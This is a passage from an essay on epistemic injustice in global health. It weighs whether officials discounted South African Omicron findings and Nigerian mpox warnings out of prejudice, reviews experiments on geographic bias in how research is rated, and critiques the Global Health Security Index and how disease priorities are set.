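Even an official who fully believed the South African figures might have kept preparing for the worst. If Omicron was a third as likely as Delta to put someone in hospital, three times as many infections would cancel the advantage, and infections doubling every three days would triple in less than five days. If it was a fifth as likely, cancelling the advantage would take about a week. SAGE likewise said on 7 December that growth and immune escape would affect admissions much more than any change in severity. The government's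 continued alarm is therefore weak evidence of whether it believed Abdullah.

### Telling caution from prejudice

Madhi observed that officials accepted bad news from South Africa and doubted good news, which either caution or prejudice could explain. Officials who think relaxing too early is worse than preparing needlessly will demand more evidence for good news wherever it comes from. Prejudiced officials would doubt good news from Johannesburg more than equally well-supported good news from Copenhagen. Madhi described only how officials treated news from South Africa, so we would need to know how they treated similar news from Europe to tell which explanation is right.

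There is a little evidence of this sort. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant*, another review, describes early studies from Imperial College London and Denmark that found no reduction in hospitalisation, but calls both unreliable because they covered too few people. If British officials had relied on those studies and set aside the larger South African ones, that would look like prejudice. However, SAGE's minutes of 16 December don't mention the Imperial study or the Danish one.

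The confidence ratings in the minutes support the innocent explanation. SAGE gave low confidence both to the South African evidence that Omicron was outgrowing Delta, which was bad news, and to the evidence that it was milder. It wanted the government to act only on the first, as one would expect if it was weighing the consequences of being wrong. On 7 December, though, it also passed on "early verbal reports" of rising South African admissions without a confidence rating. A critic could reasonably cite this against the innocent explanation, although counting admissions is simpler than comparing severity.

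The critics have a better point about the attendance lists. No expert from a South African institution is listed for 7 or 16 December, when SAGE was discussing how to interpret evidence from South African patients. Abdullah or Wolter could have answered some of its questions directly. But SAGE was normally a British committee and spent most of those meetings on British hospitals, so the absence of South African experts is weak evidence of prejudice. The preprint of 21 December, which SAGE did not discuss, is also weak evidence. It would be stronger if SAGE had discussed comparable British papers that day.

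Western officials were not alone in their caution. On 10 December, the National University of Singapore's *Omicron Variant Rapid Review* (2021) also found the data on severity insufficient, citing confounding factors and the delay before hospitalisations and deaths. Singapore is a high-income country, so this doesn't contradict Madhi, but it makes specifically Western prejudice a less likely explanation for the caution.

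Private messages between advisers, or drafts showing why they discounted a result, could settle the matter. Experiments that change only the country named on a study can show that this bias exists, but not that it affected these officials. On the evidence so far, SAGE may have given the severity findings too little weight in late December, after researchers had answered the objections about lag and age. Ordinary caution explains that about as well as prejudice does, so the fourth premise remains unproven.

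### The charge of racism

Many critics charge more broadly that racism lay behind the bans themselves. In *Between rules and resistance* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2022), Jackson, Habibi and colleagues point out that governments barred travellers from countries with no known cases, such as Namibia and Zimbabwe, but not from European countries, even though the Netherlands had the variant before South Africa reported it. They add that Canada's health minister defended the bans on the presumption that the listed countries had difficulty tracking what was happening inside them. They conclude that fear and racism with colonial roots drove the bans at least in part, along with economic motives and fear of losing votes.

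The Dutch example is limited evidence because the news came out on 30 November, after the first bans. It counts only against governments that failed to revise their lists afterwards. The Canadian minister's remark is stronger evidence because it concerns credibility. It implied that reports of no cases from Malawi or Nigeria counted for little. Health officials in those countries may therefore have a better claim to have suffered testimonial injustice than the South African scientists, whom everyone believed about the variant. Whether the minister's doubt was fair depends on how much each country was testing and sequencing, and doubting the countries as a group suggests that nobody had checked.

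Jackson and colleagues consider the objection that geography, health system capacity or experience with other diseases might explain the choice of countries. They reply that many of these factors are themselves products of colonialism. That may be true, but an official who notes that a country has few laboratories is not prejudiced for doing so, even if colonial rule is the reason it has few. The reply therefore supports a claim of structural injustice like Bhakuni and Abimbola's, but gives little support to the claim that racist assumptions motivated particular ministers.

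There is also evidence that governments close borders out of habit, regardless of which country is affected. The open letter published by Polity expresses surprise that Mauritius, Rwanda, Angola and Egypt brought in their own restrictions. In *The ethics of the Omicron travel ban*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe border closure as the first thing governments do whenever COVID-19 rebounds, and mention that Switzerland barred unvaccinated Britons after Britain found its first cases. A purely racial explanation can't account for these measures. But there still needs to be a justification for why Switzerland admitted vaccinated Britons while England refused non-residents from the listed African countries even if they were vaccinated.

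Three political scientists at the University of Johannesburg argue in Daily Maverick's *South Africa’s Omicron transparency and resulting travel bans* that Western governments have a different prejudice: they associate Africa with disease and see Africans as carriers of it. Someone with that prejudice need not think badly of South African laboratories. They would immediately believe an alarm from one because it fits what they expect, but would be suspicious of good news from the same laboratory. This is the pattern Madhi described. Fricker's definition may not cover this prejudice, which concerns the place and its people as patients, and only indirectly the scientists as speakers. It is also as hard to prove as the simpler version, because a cautious official without it would behave the same way.

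Critics who raise race may face a second kind of disbelief. Mnyanda (2021), in *Omicron, eager scientists and insincere ‘friends’ a deadly combination for Africa*, wrote from a British quarantine hotel that anyone who pointed out that all the red-listed countries were African should expect to be accused of playing the "race card". The observation was true and easy to check. Anyone who dismissed it because of who made it would have committed a testimonial injustice, whatever the reasons for the ban.

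### Complaints that need no disbelief

Several other complaints about the bans do not depend on what officials believed. The simplest is that southern Africa bore the losses from a warning that every country could use. President Cyril Ramaphosa said that northern countries had decided to "punish the excellence from Africa", according to Meyer, and South Africa's foreign ministry said that excellent science "should be applauded and not punished", according to The Conversation. Both remarks presuppose that foreign governments recognised the science as excellent. This complaint is about fairness, and the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence that officials disbelieved the scientists.

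Critics also say the bans were discriminatory, and some, including Jackson and colleagues, say they breached Article 43 of the International Health Regulations. Both complaints are stronger about the bans in mid-December than in their first few days. But a government owes these duties to other states and to travellers, and it can breach them while believing every scientist involved.

The complaint can still be epistemic without proof that anyone disbelieved a report, because speakers may withhold testimony before anyone can disbelieve it. In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson introduced the term "testimonial smothering" for cases where speakers limit their testimony to what their audience has shown it can handle, a definition The Feminist Wire quotes in an interview with her. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describe the speaker as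 responding to a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply what it hears.

Smothering did not happen with Omicron. The South African team expected travel bans and reported the variant anyway, and Abdullah published his ward figures within days of collecting them. The idea is more useful for thinking about the next outbreak, but it doesn't explain every decision to withhold information. A health ministry that hides a variant because it expects a ban is usually afraid that foreign governments will believe the report, so its silence is better described as deterrence. Smothering would be a better description if scientists announced a variant but withheld early signs that it was mild, because they had learned in December 2021 that nobody abroad would take such signs seriously from them.

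## Evidence that findings from poorer countries are believed less

The minutes of one British committee could not show whether prejudice caused its doubts about Omicron's severity. But prejudice is a more likely explanation in any single case if experts routinely give less credit to research from poorer countries. Many critics are sure that they do. *Decolonizing global health* (Amri, Filart and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on decolonising the field and found that epistemic injustice was one of three central ideas. Experiments support the critics less than one might expect.

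### Experiments that change only the source

Researchers in poor countries publish less and receive fewer citations, but that could be because they have less money, do weaker studies or choose topics that matter mainly at home. An experiment avoids this problem by showing people the same text under different names. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020) found only three randomised studies of geographic bias in how people judge research, although it left out an earlier one by Matthew Harris, a member of the team.

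Harris also ran one of the three, published in 2017. He and his colleagues asked 347 clinicians in England to rate four published abstracts from 0 to 100 for the strength of the evidence, its relevance to them, and how likely they were to recommend the paper to a colleague. Four weeks later they rated the same abstracts again, but with the sources switched between universities in rich countries and universities in Ethiopia and Malawi. The clinicians thought they were taking a speed-reading survey, and only three mentioned a change. A rich-country source raised the average rating for relevance by 4.5 points and for recommendation by about 3 points. It raised the rating for strength by only 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.8, so there may have been no effect on strength.

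The trial therefore doesn't clearly show that the clinicians believed the African findings less. They thought the findings were less useful, and a doctor in Leeds may have good reason to think that about a study of HIV services in Malawi. That reason is weaker for a trial of a cholesterol drug. According to Reuters Health's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, the abstract for the cholesterol trial produced the widest gap, with clinicians rating it 25% more relevant when it came from Harvard or Freiburg. But this was the largest of twelve comparisons, so it probably overstates the effect. Harvard is also more famous than most universities in rich countries, so its name may explain some of the gap.

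In the earlier trial, *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality* (2015), Harris, Macinko and colleagues showed four abstracts to 899 American public health academics, fewer than one in ten of those they had invited. The academics were more likely to recommend one of the abstracts when its source was a rich country (odds ratio 1.28). The source made no significant difference to their recommendations of the other three, or to their ratings of the strength of the evidence in any of the four. Even if there were no bias, eight comparisons would produce at least one significant difference up to a third of the time.

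The largest experiment, reported in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), found even less bias. In it, 4,147 scientists in six fields rated an abstract attributed to a leading American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one in a country with lower scientific standing. On a scale from 4 to 20, changing the country or the university's rank made an average difference of less than 0.3 points, with 99% confidence. Of 36 comparisons within particular fields, two were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the less prestigious university. The other was among public health researchers, whose odds of wanting to open the full paper were 37% lower when the less prestigious university was outside the United States.

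Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues (2022), in *When the messenger is more important than the message*, tested people who work on health in French-speaking Africa. They randomly assigned 233 participants to read one of seven versions of a policy brief about containing infectious diseases. The versions differed only in which organisation's name and logo they carried, if any. Overall, it made no significant difference whether the organisation was African or Western. But that average combined opposite results for universities and donors:

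| Named author of the brief | Average quality rating (1–5) | Average likelihood of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Western university | 4.20 | 3.64 |
| African university | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Western donor | 3.94 | 3.23 |
| African donor | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| Western office of an international organisation | 4.07 | 3.85 |
| African office of an international organisation | 3.76 | 3.51 |
| None | 3.66 | 3.11 |

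After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Fillol and colleagues estimate that the African university's brief scored 21% lower than the Western university's on quality and 18% lower on likely use. The African donor's brief scored 13% higher than the Western donor's on quality. I find these figures fragile, and some other readers would too.

Only about 35 people read each university's brief, and the unadjusted gap in quality between the two is 14%. Each row of the table represents a single organisation, so nobody can separate the effect of its location from the effect of its reputation. The team also looked at preliminary results before deciding to stop recruiting, which makes chance findings more likely.

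Participants rated the brief with no named author about as highly for quality as the African university's brief, so the Western university's name seems to have added credibility more than the African university's name removed it. That would give Western universities an unfair advantage, but Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires that someone be believed too little.

Records of real reviewing show little bias by country either, but bias could easily exist without showing up in them. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that experts gave to biomedical papers. Gender and global affiliation explained less than 1% of the variation, while the judges' own habits explained far more. Yet if one paper in twenty came from a poorer country, judges could mark all those papers down by almost half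 a standard deviation and the penalty would still explain only 1% of the variation. The experts also chose which papers to rate, so the data leave out any paper they ignored. Nielsen's experiment has the same gap, because scientists may discard work from less reputable places without reading the abstract.

Even if readers clearly rated research from poorer countries lower, that would not prove prejudice. Walter Kukull, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Reuters Health that the English clinicians may have doubted whether a poor country had the resources or expertise to do the research. He thought this could be a deliberate judgement about trust. Someone who has only an abstract must guess how carefully the researchers worked, and a university's resources are relevant to that guess. The experiments can show that people use the source's name, but not whether they give it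 too much weight.

### What Nigerian doctors suspected about mpox

Mpox, then called monkeypox, is a relative of smallpox that people in Central and West Africa occasionally caught from animals. Until 2017 most patients were children, and outbreaks died out. That September Dimie Ogoina, an infectious disease specialist at a teaching hospital in southern Nigeria, examined an 11-year-old boy who had mpox. Most of the patients who followed were young men, many with genital lesions, and more than 60% said they had recently had several sexual partners. Ogoina suspected that sex was helping to spread the virus. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, about 80% of transmission was sexual, according to Ogoina, Dalhat and colleagues in *Mpox Epidemiology and Risk Factors, Nigeria, 2022*.

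Pulitzer Center's *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), an investigation by journalists at *Science*, gives the fullest account of how people received Ogoina's suspicion. He felt that the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control was too cautious about raising the possibility in public. Adesola Yinka-Ogunleye, who led the agency's investigation, knew that he was convinced but was less sure herself, because mpox also spreads through other close contact and shared objects. WVTF's *the doctor to detect the monkeypox outbreak tried to warn* (2022) reports more bluntly that Nigerian officials would not listen.

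Ogoina says he met stronger scepticism abroad. He told Michigan Public (2022) that someone at an international meeting had instructed him not to say sexual transmission was possible. In 2019 a reviewer of one of his papers called it "quite reckless to speculate" about sexual transmission when the literature contained no epidemiological data on it.

He did publish it, in April 2019. In *The 2017 human monkeypox outbreak in Nigeria*, Ogoina, Izibewule and colleagues (2019) described 21 patients and called sexual transmission "plausible in some of these patients", through either skin contact during sex or genital secretions. They asked for further studies. The passage was on the eighth page, and few people noticed it.

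Scarce data explains much of this. The hospital could do additional laboratory tests on only eight of the 21 patients. Two had HIV and two tested positive for syphilis, which fitted Ogoina's idea but could not establish it. No laboratory in Nigeria could diagnose mpox when the outbreak began. Earlier in 2017 Bolaji Otike-Odibi, a dermatologist in Port Harcourt, had treated four patients with similar lesions and recorded their sexual histories. Nobody had disbelieved her, but she didn't learn what the disease was until newspapers reported Ogoina's cases. More money for testing and surveillance would have helped, although in these accounts Ogoina complains of scepticism, not of refused grants.

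But richer countries missed the pattern too, and poor laboratories cannot explain that. Between 2018 and 2021, Britain, the United States, Israel and Singapore reported nine cases linked to travel from Nigeria, including three men with genital lesions. These countries had well-equipped laboratories and could examine the patients directly. Their failure suggests that experts everywhere were holding on to an old view of the disease, in which it came from animals and soon died out. That view would have made them doubt Ogoina even if they had no prejudice against Nigerian doctors.

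The *Science* journalists report that this reception made both Ogoina and Yinka-Ogunleye cautious about what they wrote. This is closer to testimonial smothering than anything in the Omicron case, since they toned down a claim they expected others to reject. But Yinka-Ogunleye also had her own doubts, so the cautious wording was partly sincere.

### Complaints about Ebola and COVID-19

Fillol and colleagues also cite two broader complaints from a 2017 conference paper by Lauer. She argued that outside speakers and international actors discredited African experts during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, and that North American coverage blamed selfishness for a strike by health workers in Sierra Leone, when they were protesting against the privatisation of health centres by British expatriates. If she is right, the coverage may also have made the strikers less credible on medical matters. But to establish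 testimonial injustice, we would need to know which expert claims people rejected and how good the evidence for them was.

Dalglish complained in *The Lancet* in 2020 that global health experts gave African and Asian countries too little recognition for acting early against COVID-19. This complaint is about which countries are seen as competent, and experts could underrate a country's overall response while believing every case count it reports. A poor reputation could still affect how people receive the country's next warning.

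### From capacity to credibility

Kukull links a country's resources to the credibility of its researchers. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025), in *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, examine a similar link in English law. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people lack capacity for a particular decision if a mental impairment leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. An assessor, usually a health or social care professional, assesses this from the person's answers to questions. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra argue that the assessor must therefore also judge whether the person is credible.

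One of Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra's examples is "Anna", a 46-year-old woman with diabetes, a mild learning disability and a suspected personality disorder. She wanted to leave a care home and had written her own care plan. A psychiatrist found that she lacked capacity, partly on the grounds that she was rigid and refused to consider other views. They think the psychiatrist also treated her as someone whose knowledge did not count. After such a finding, other people decide what is in her best interests, and her own view carries less weight. The problem is circular, because Anna can show that she has capacity only if the assessor finds her credible, and a finding that she lacks it makes her less credible to everyone else.

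They do not apply the argument to countries, where it only partly fits. An assessor has to rely heavily on what Anna says, but outsiders can check a laboratory without trusting its director, for instance by sending it samples whose contents they already know. Weak laboratories are also a good reason to doubt some reports, since a country's report of no cases means little if it cannot test for the virus. Canada's health minister applied this reasoning to a whole group of countries when defending the Omicron bans.

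The Act makes assessors judge capacity separately for each decision, and outsiders should likewise judge a country's capacity separately for each kind of claim. In September 2017 Nigeria could not confirm a case of mpox, but that did not affect whether Ogoina could recognise a genital ulcer or ask a patient about recent partners. A country can be caught in the same circular reasoning as Anna if outsiders doubt its doctors because they doubt its laboratories, and then cite the lack of accepted findings as further evidence of low capacity.

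### A test for warranted doubt

Doubt about a source is warranted to the extent that the source is more likely to be wrong. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose the odds that a new variant is present are 1 to 9, and two laboratories would each detect it 90% of the time. One gives a false positive 1% of the time and the other 5%. A positive result from the first raises the odds to 10 to 1, but one from the second raises them only to 2 to 1, so it is reasonable to believe the second laboratory less. If the second laboratory repeats the test, with errors independent of those in the first test, another positive result raises the odds to 36 to 1. Anyone who still seriously doubts the finding then needs a reason other than the laboratory's error rate.

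Nobody knows these numbers in the first week of an outbreak, but four questions can take their place:

1. Does the doubt rest on something that makes this particular claim more likely to be wrong?
2. Would the doubter have treated the same evidence from a richer country in the same way?
3. Did the doubter say what evidence would be enough, and accept it when it came?
4. Given what was at stake, did the doubter help anyone to look for that evidence, or at least not get in the way?

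The second question is hardest to answer from a single case, but a record of many decisions can help. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes even its rejected papers public. Among borderline papers with equal reviewer scores, the organisers were slightly less likely to accept those from authors outside the top 25 institutions. If they held these authors to a higher standard, the papers they rejected should have done better afterwards than other rejected papers with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, either for less prestigious institutions or for countries outside the rich West. However, this test would not detect bias if organisers used a university's name as an accurate guide to average quality, even if they turned down some good papers because of where they came from.

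Applying the same method to outbreak warnings would require a record of false alarms as well as correct warnings. Ogoina's warning is well known because he was right, and journalists rarely interview Nigerian doctors whose suspicions proved wrong. His case can't show how often foreign experts wrongly dismiss such warnings, but the four questions help distinguish among the people who doubted him.

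Yinka-Ogunleye's doubts about the specific claim look warranted, because other kinds of close contact could have caused some of the same cases. She also co-authored the paper that called for more research. The reviewer does worse on the third question, because they asked for data that were already in the literature, which no first report of a new route of transmission could supply. They could have asked for sexual histories or more careful wording instead. The person who told Ogoina to keep quiet fails the fourth question as well. Asking mpox patients about their recent partners would have taken very little effort, and discouraging a doctor from raising the possibility made it less likely that anyone would ask.

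Both of them responded unreasonably to Ogoina's suspicion, but whether they wronged him in Fricker's sense depends on whether they would have listened to a doctor from London with the same 21 patients. Nobody has shown that they would have, and the cases that richer countries missed are a reason to think they might not have.

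## Whose concepts and measures define a health threat

Doctors who heard Ogoina suggest that sex was spreading mpox understood him, even if they thought him reckless. Critics of global health describe a different problem, which can arise even when outsiders believe everything a country tells them. Institutions in rich countries largely choose the categories, indicators and research priorities of global health security. The critics argue that some serious problems in poorer countries therefore don't count as threats, and that some of what those countries do well doesn't count as preparedness.

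### Missing concepts and ignored ones

Critics often call this hermeneutical injustice. In Fricker's strict sense, the term means that people lack the shared concepts to make sense of their own experience, as women with postpartum depression once did. Critics also use it loosely, for cases where everyone has the concept but the people in charge do not measure the problem, fund work on it or put it on a list.

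Bhaumik (2024), in *On the nature and structure of epistemic injustice*, describes the American doctor Samuel Cartwright, whom the Medical Association of Louisiana chose to study the health of Black people. Cartwright reported a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away, and a medical journal published his findings. The people who ran away knew why they had done so. They had the right concept but no power to make doctors use it, which is the situation Goetze describes.

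A critic who says a concept is missing has to show more than its absence from a list, because many people may still be able to describe the problem. The remedy also differs. If the concept is missing, somebody has to develop it, probably by talking to others with the same experience. If officials are ignoring an existing concept, new vocabulary won't help much, and it makes more sense to change who sets budgets and chooses indicators.

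### How the Global Health Security Index scores a country

The best-known measure of preparedness is the Global Health Security Index. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, first published it in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed the framework. Researchers then used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. Each category has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their weighted average.

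Countries scored an average of 40.2 on the Global Health Security Index, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand joint 35th with 54.0.

Razavi, Erondu and Okereke (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index*, argue that the index's indicators favour the priorities of rich countries. Their main example is biosafety, which means preventing laboratory accidents with dangerous microbes. A ministry with many malaria patients and little money may be right to spend almost nothing on biosafety, but its country scores lower as a result. A good emergency plan earns no points if the government has not published it. A country also loses points for having more of its people in cities, however well it manages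 urban health.

These are good reasons to distrust small differences between countries. They don't show hermeneutical injustice in the strict sense, because a health minister who puts malaria first understands the decision and can explain it to anyone.

### The index and deaths from COVID-19

The countries at the top of the index did badly in the first months of the pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, on their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. Countries that ranked higher on the index tended to do worse. Some of the data were bad, including a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible, and one of 0.45% for Britain,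 which must reflect missing records. But reported deaths alone show a large difference, with 495 per million people in Britain and 260 in the United States, compared with four in New Zealand.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, looked at more countries and found that higher index scores were associated with slightly more deaths. After they adjusted for other factors, this association was not significant, but the association with age was. Each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that forms part of WHO's monitoring, predicted deaths no better than the index.

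However, deaths early in a pandemic are a poor test of preparedness. Rich countries have older populations, find and report more of their COVID-19 deaths, and probably got the virus sooner because they have many air travellers. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer and found that the relationship had reversed by July 2021.

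The most thorough defence of the index is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. To avoid relying on reported deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They then adjusted for age with this ratio:

excess deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

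The ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if the country had suffered American death rates at every age. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 excess deaths per million people. At American rates, the first country, which has an older population, would have had 3,000, and the second, which has a younger one, would have had 500. Their ratios are 0.33 and 2, so the second country did six times worse after accounting for the age of its population.

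In the table, a positive correlation means that countries with higher scores had more deaths.

| Study | Deaths counted | Correlation with index score |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported, to 1 July 2020 | 0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported, early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Estimated excess, 2020–21 | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Same, adjusted for age | −0.39 |

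The association in the last row remained after the team adjusted for national income, but it depended on whose estimates of excess deaths they used. Their main estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. The association disappeared when they used estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the team worked for NTI, which co-owns the index, though they deserve credit for publishing a result that weakens their case. Even on the team's preferred estimates, the United States ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries.

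A newer study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the index mostly measures how developed a country is. Higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but the association was not significant in most years when the study looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. Both groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is little evidence that a better score saves lives among countries of similar wealth, which is what a health minister would want to know.

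The index's makers can reply that it measures what a country is able to do, which its government may fail to do. That fairly describes the American response, but it also means that the 2023 study doesn't vindicate the index.

### Whether the index overlooks poorer countries' competence

A bad measure of preparedness isn't necessarily unjust to poorer countries. The index's most embarrassing mistakes were overrating the United States and underrating New Zealand, rich countries that had not been excluded from global health. It ranked Thailand, a middle-income country, sixth in 2019.

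If the index overlooks the competence of poor countries, they should have done better in the pandemic than their scores implied. On Ledesma and colleagues' main figures, sub-Saharan Africa did not. It had the lowest average score of any region, 32.9, and its average death ratio was 2.85, compared with 1.79 worldwide. The estimates from WHO and *The Economist* are more compatible with the critics' view, since they show low-scoring countries doing no worse than others. The estimates disagree partly because many poor countries do not register most of their deaths, and Jang and colleagues could include only countries with complete monthly records. The data are therefore weakest for the countries that critics say the index underrates.

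Evidence on detection is limited. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported imported cases. Haider and colleagues found that air travel from China explained most of the differences in how soon these countries reported them, and that the index explained very little more. Skill or luck may explain why Nepal, which had few air travellers from China, found its first case 25 days after the outbreak became known, sooner than most countries with many more.

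*Casualties of preparedness* (Mahajan 2021) argues that better indicators would not have fixed the index, because the field defines security too narrowly, as having the technical equipment to detect and contain new diseases. The index's later history partly supports this. Its makers concluded that the 2019 edition had given too little weight to health systems and the risk environment, so in 2021 they weighted all six categories equally, but the United States still came first. Equal weights would hardly have changed the 2019 results either, with the United States scoring about 83, the United Kingdom 77 and New Zealand 55.

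The index already contained some of the broader ideas that Mahajan's argument implies it lacked. *United States of America* (2021), its profile of the country, gives a score of 33.5 for access to healthcare, far below the world average of 55.2. Another of the index's measures, government effectiveness, was more closely associated with lower death ratios than any of its measures of laboratories or surveillance. But a reader who looked only at the overall ranking would not have noticed that the index measured these things.

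### What African experts changed

The usual defence of common indicators is that nobody can compare countries without them. A donor funding laboratories needs to know where they are scarce, and if each government defined preparedness for itself, most would probably rate themselves as prepared. This is a good reason to ask every country the same questions, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. Razavi and colleagues would rather use the index to track each country's progress over time. That avoids some unfair comparisons, but it still measures countries with questions that may suit some of them badly.

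In July 2026 NTI and its partners, now including the Science for Africa Foundation, published a version for Africa with 190 questions. According to AHS Index's *Methodology* (2026), feedback from a group of African expert advisers affected 21 questions, mostly their wording. Two years earlier, an international panel had already changed 38 questions, including 16 that it added. The African group first met in May 2025, a month before the research began, so it had little time to rethink the framework.

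Still, a measure added late, the share of health facilities without electricity, shows why it matters who is consulted. It required no new concept, yet two editions of the global index had been published without it.

The African experts also chose biosafety and biosecurity as a priority, which counts against Razavi and colleagues' view that these are mainly concerns of rich countries. The *Africa Health Security Index* lists 17 people in the group, and at least four of them work on biosafety or biological threats, so a group of district doctors might have chosen differently.

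Even the choice of scale affects the scores. African countries averaged 29 out of 100 in the 2021 global index, but the new AHS Index (2026) puts their 2021 average at 32.4, because its makers revised the questions and rescaled the scores to compare African countries only with each other. The average has since risen to 41.5, which Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026) describes as the continent being nearly 30% more prepared than five years ago. That percentage means little, since a different scale would have produced a different one. The ranking within Africa is more informative, and South Africa, whose laboratories helped find Omicron, comes first.

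### Snakebite and the list of neglected diseases

Lists can matter as much as scores, and a place on WHO's list of neglected tropical diseases helps a disease attract attention and money. One condition for listing is that the disease must be "immediately amenable to broad control, elimination or eradication". Bhaumik argues that this favours diseases that health workers can prevent by handing out drugs to whole populations. Snakebite can't be prevented this way, so advocates for listing it had to present antivenom, which only treats people after a bite, as a similar quick solution. WHO later accepted noma, a disease that destroys the tissues of the face, without any such solution, so WHO does not seem to apply the condition consistently.

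The snakebite case is hermeneutical injustice only in the loose sense. Everyone knows what a snakebite is, and people in farming villages know better than most how dangerous one can be, but snakebite lacked a place in a classification. Bhaumik also reports that when the African Society of Venimology complained that African experts had too small a role in the campaign, others dismissed the complaint as an attempt to create controversy. The complaint was about credibility, and dismissing it would be testimonial injustice if the reason was prejudice.

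Organisations in countries where these diseases are mostly absent also received about 75% of direct research funding between 2007 and 2022, according to Bhaumik. He says funders defend such arrangements by citing corruption and weak capacity in affected countries, without supporting data. Researchers in those countries get few chances to lead projects, so they can't build the record that would make them credible leaders. This complaint is again more about credibility than about missing concepts.

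Snakebite also illustrates the objection that local beliefs can be wrong. *Repositioning Global Health* (Sarfo and Owusuaa, 2026) cites studies from Kenya, South Africa and Gabon in which 30% to 90% of people with snakebites went first to a traditional healer or herbalist. It criticizes the field of global health for dismissing healers' and herbalists' remedies as unscientific with little effort to investigate them.

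People's trust in a remedy is weak evidence that it works. Many snakebites inject little or no venom, so healers see patients recover whatever the treatment, but a patient with a serious bite who goes to a healer first loses time before getting antivenom. Patients do know how far away the clinic is, what it charges and whether it had antivenom on their last visit. A health ministry can accept their reports on these points and still test the herbs, which is roughly what Sarfo and Owusuaa recommend. Doubting a herbal remedy is not an injustice if the ministry would demand the same evidence from a drug company.

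### Whose data count in research on drug resistance

Cheah, Lewycka and de Vries (2025), in *Tracing epistemic injustice in global antimicrobial resistance research*, make a similar complaint about antimicrobial resistance, the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Resistance does most harm in poorer countries, but WHO and international funders largely set the research priorities. A recent WHO committee on those priorities acknowledged that Europe and the Americas were over-represented, and linked this to greater investment in academic research there.

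Cheah and colleagues think such committees tend to favour the problems their members see at home. Most funding goes to basic research and new antibiotics, and policy concentrates on hospitals and people who take too many antibiotics. Cheap diagnostic tests, prescribing in local clinics, antibiotic use on farms and infection prevention get less attention. Missing data make this worse, because a hospital without a laboratory may treat many resistant infections without recording any, and whoever estimates the global burden has to guess.

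Researchers had already described these blind spots in leading journals, in papers that Cheah and colleagues cite. So the concepts exist, and at worst the people who set priorities give them too little weight. The stricter charge fits better where communities pass on knowledge about illness and medicines by word of mouth and that knowledge never reaches an English-language journal. Even then, the communities understand their own practices, so this case is again closer to Goetze's version than to Fricker's.

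The commentary also doesn't show that a more representative committee would choose differently. The African index gives some reason for doubt, since its African advisers kept most of the questions unchanged, although a committee that wrote its own questions might depart further from the original. It also isn't obvious that funding new antibiotics neglects the poor, who will need them too, though they will benefit only if they can afford them.

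The commentary's most concrete example of harm is about rapid malaria tests, which health services introduced so that clinics would stop giving malaria drugs to people without malaria. Antibiotic prescribing then rose in Afghanistan, Uganda and Tanzania. A nurse who has ruled out malaria still has a feverish patient to treat, and antibiotics are the obvious alternative. Many nurses could probably have predicted this, but Cheah and colleagues don't say whether anyone asked them.

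## Whether penalties for reporting make countries hide outbreaks

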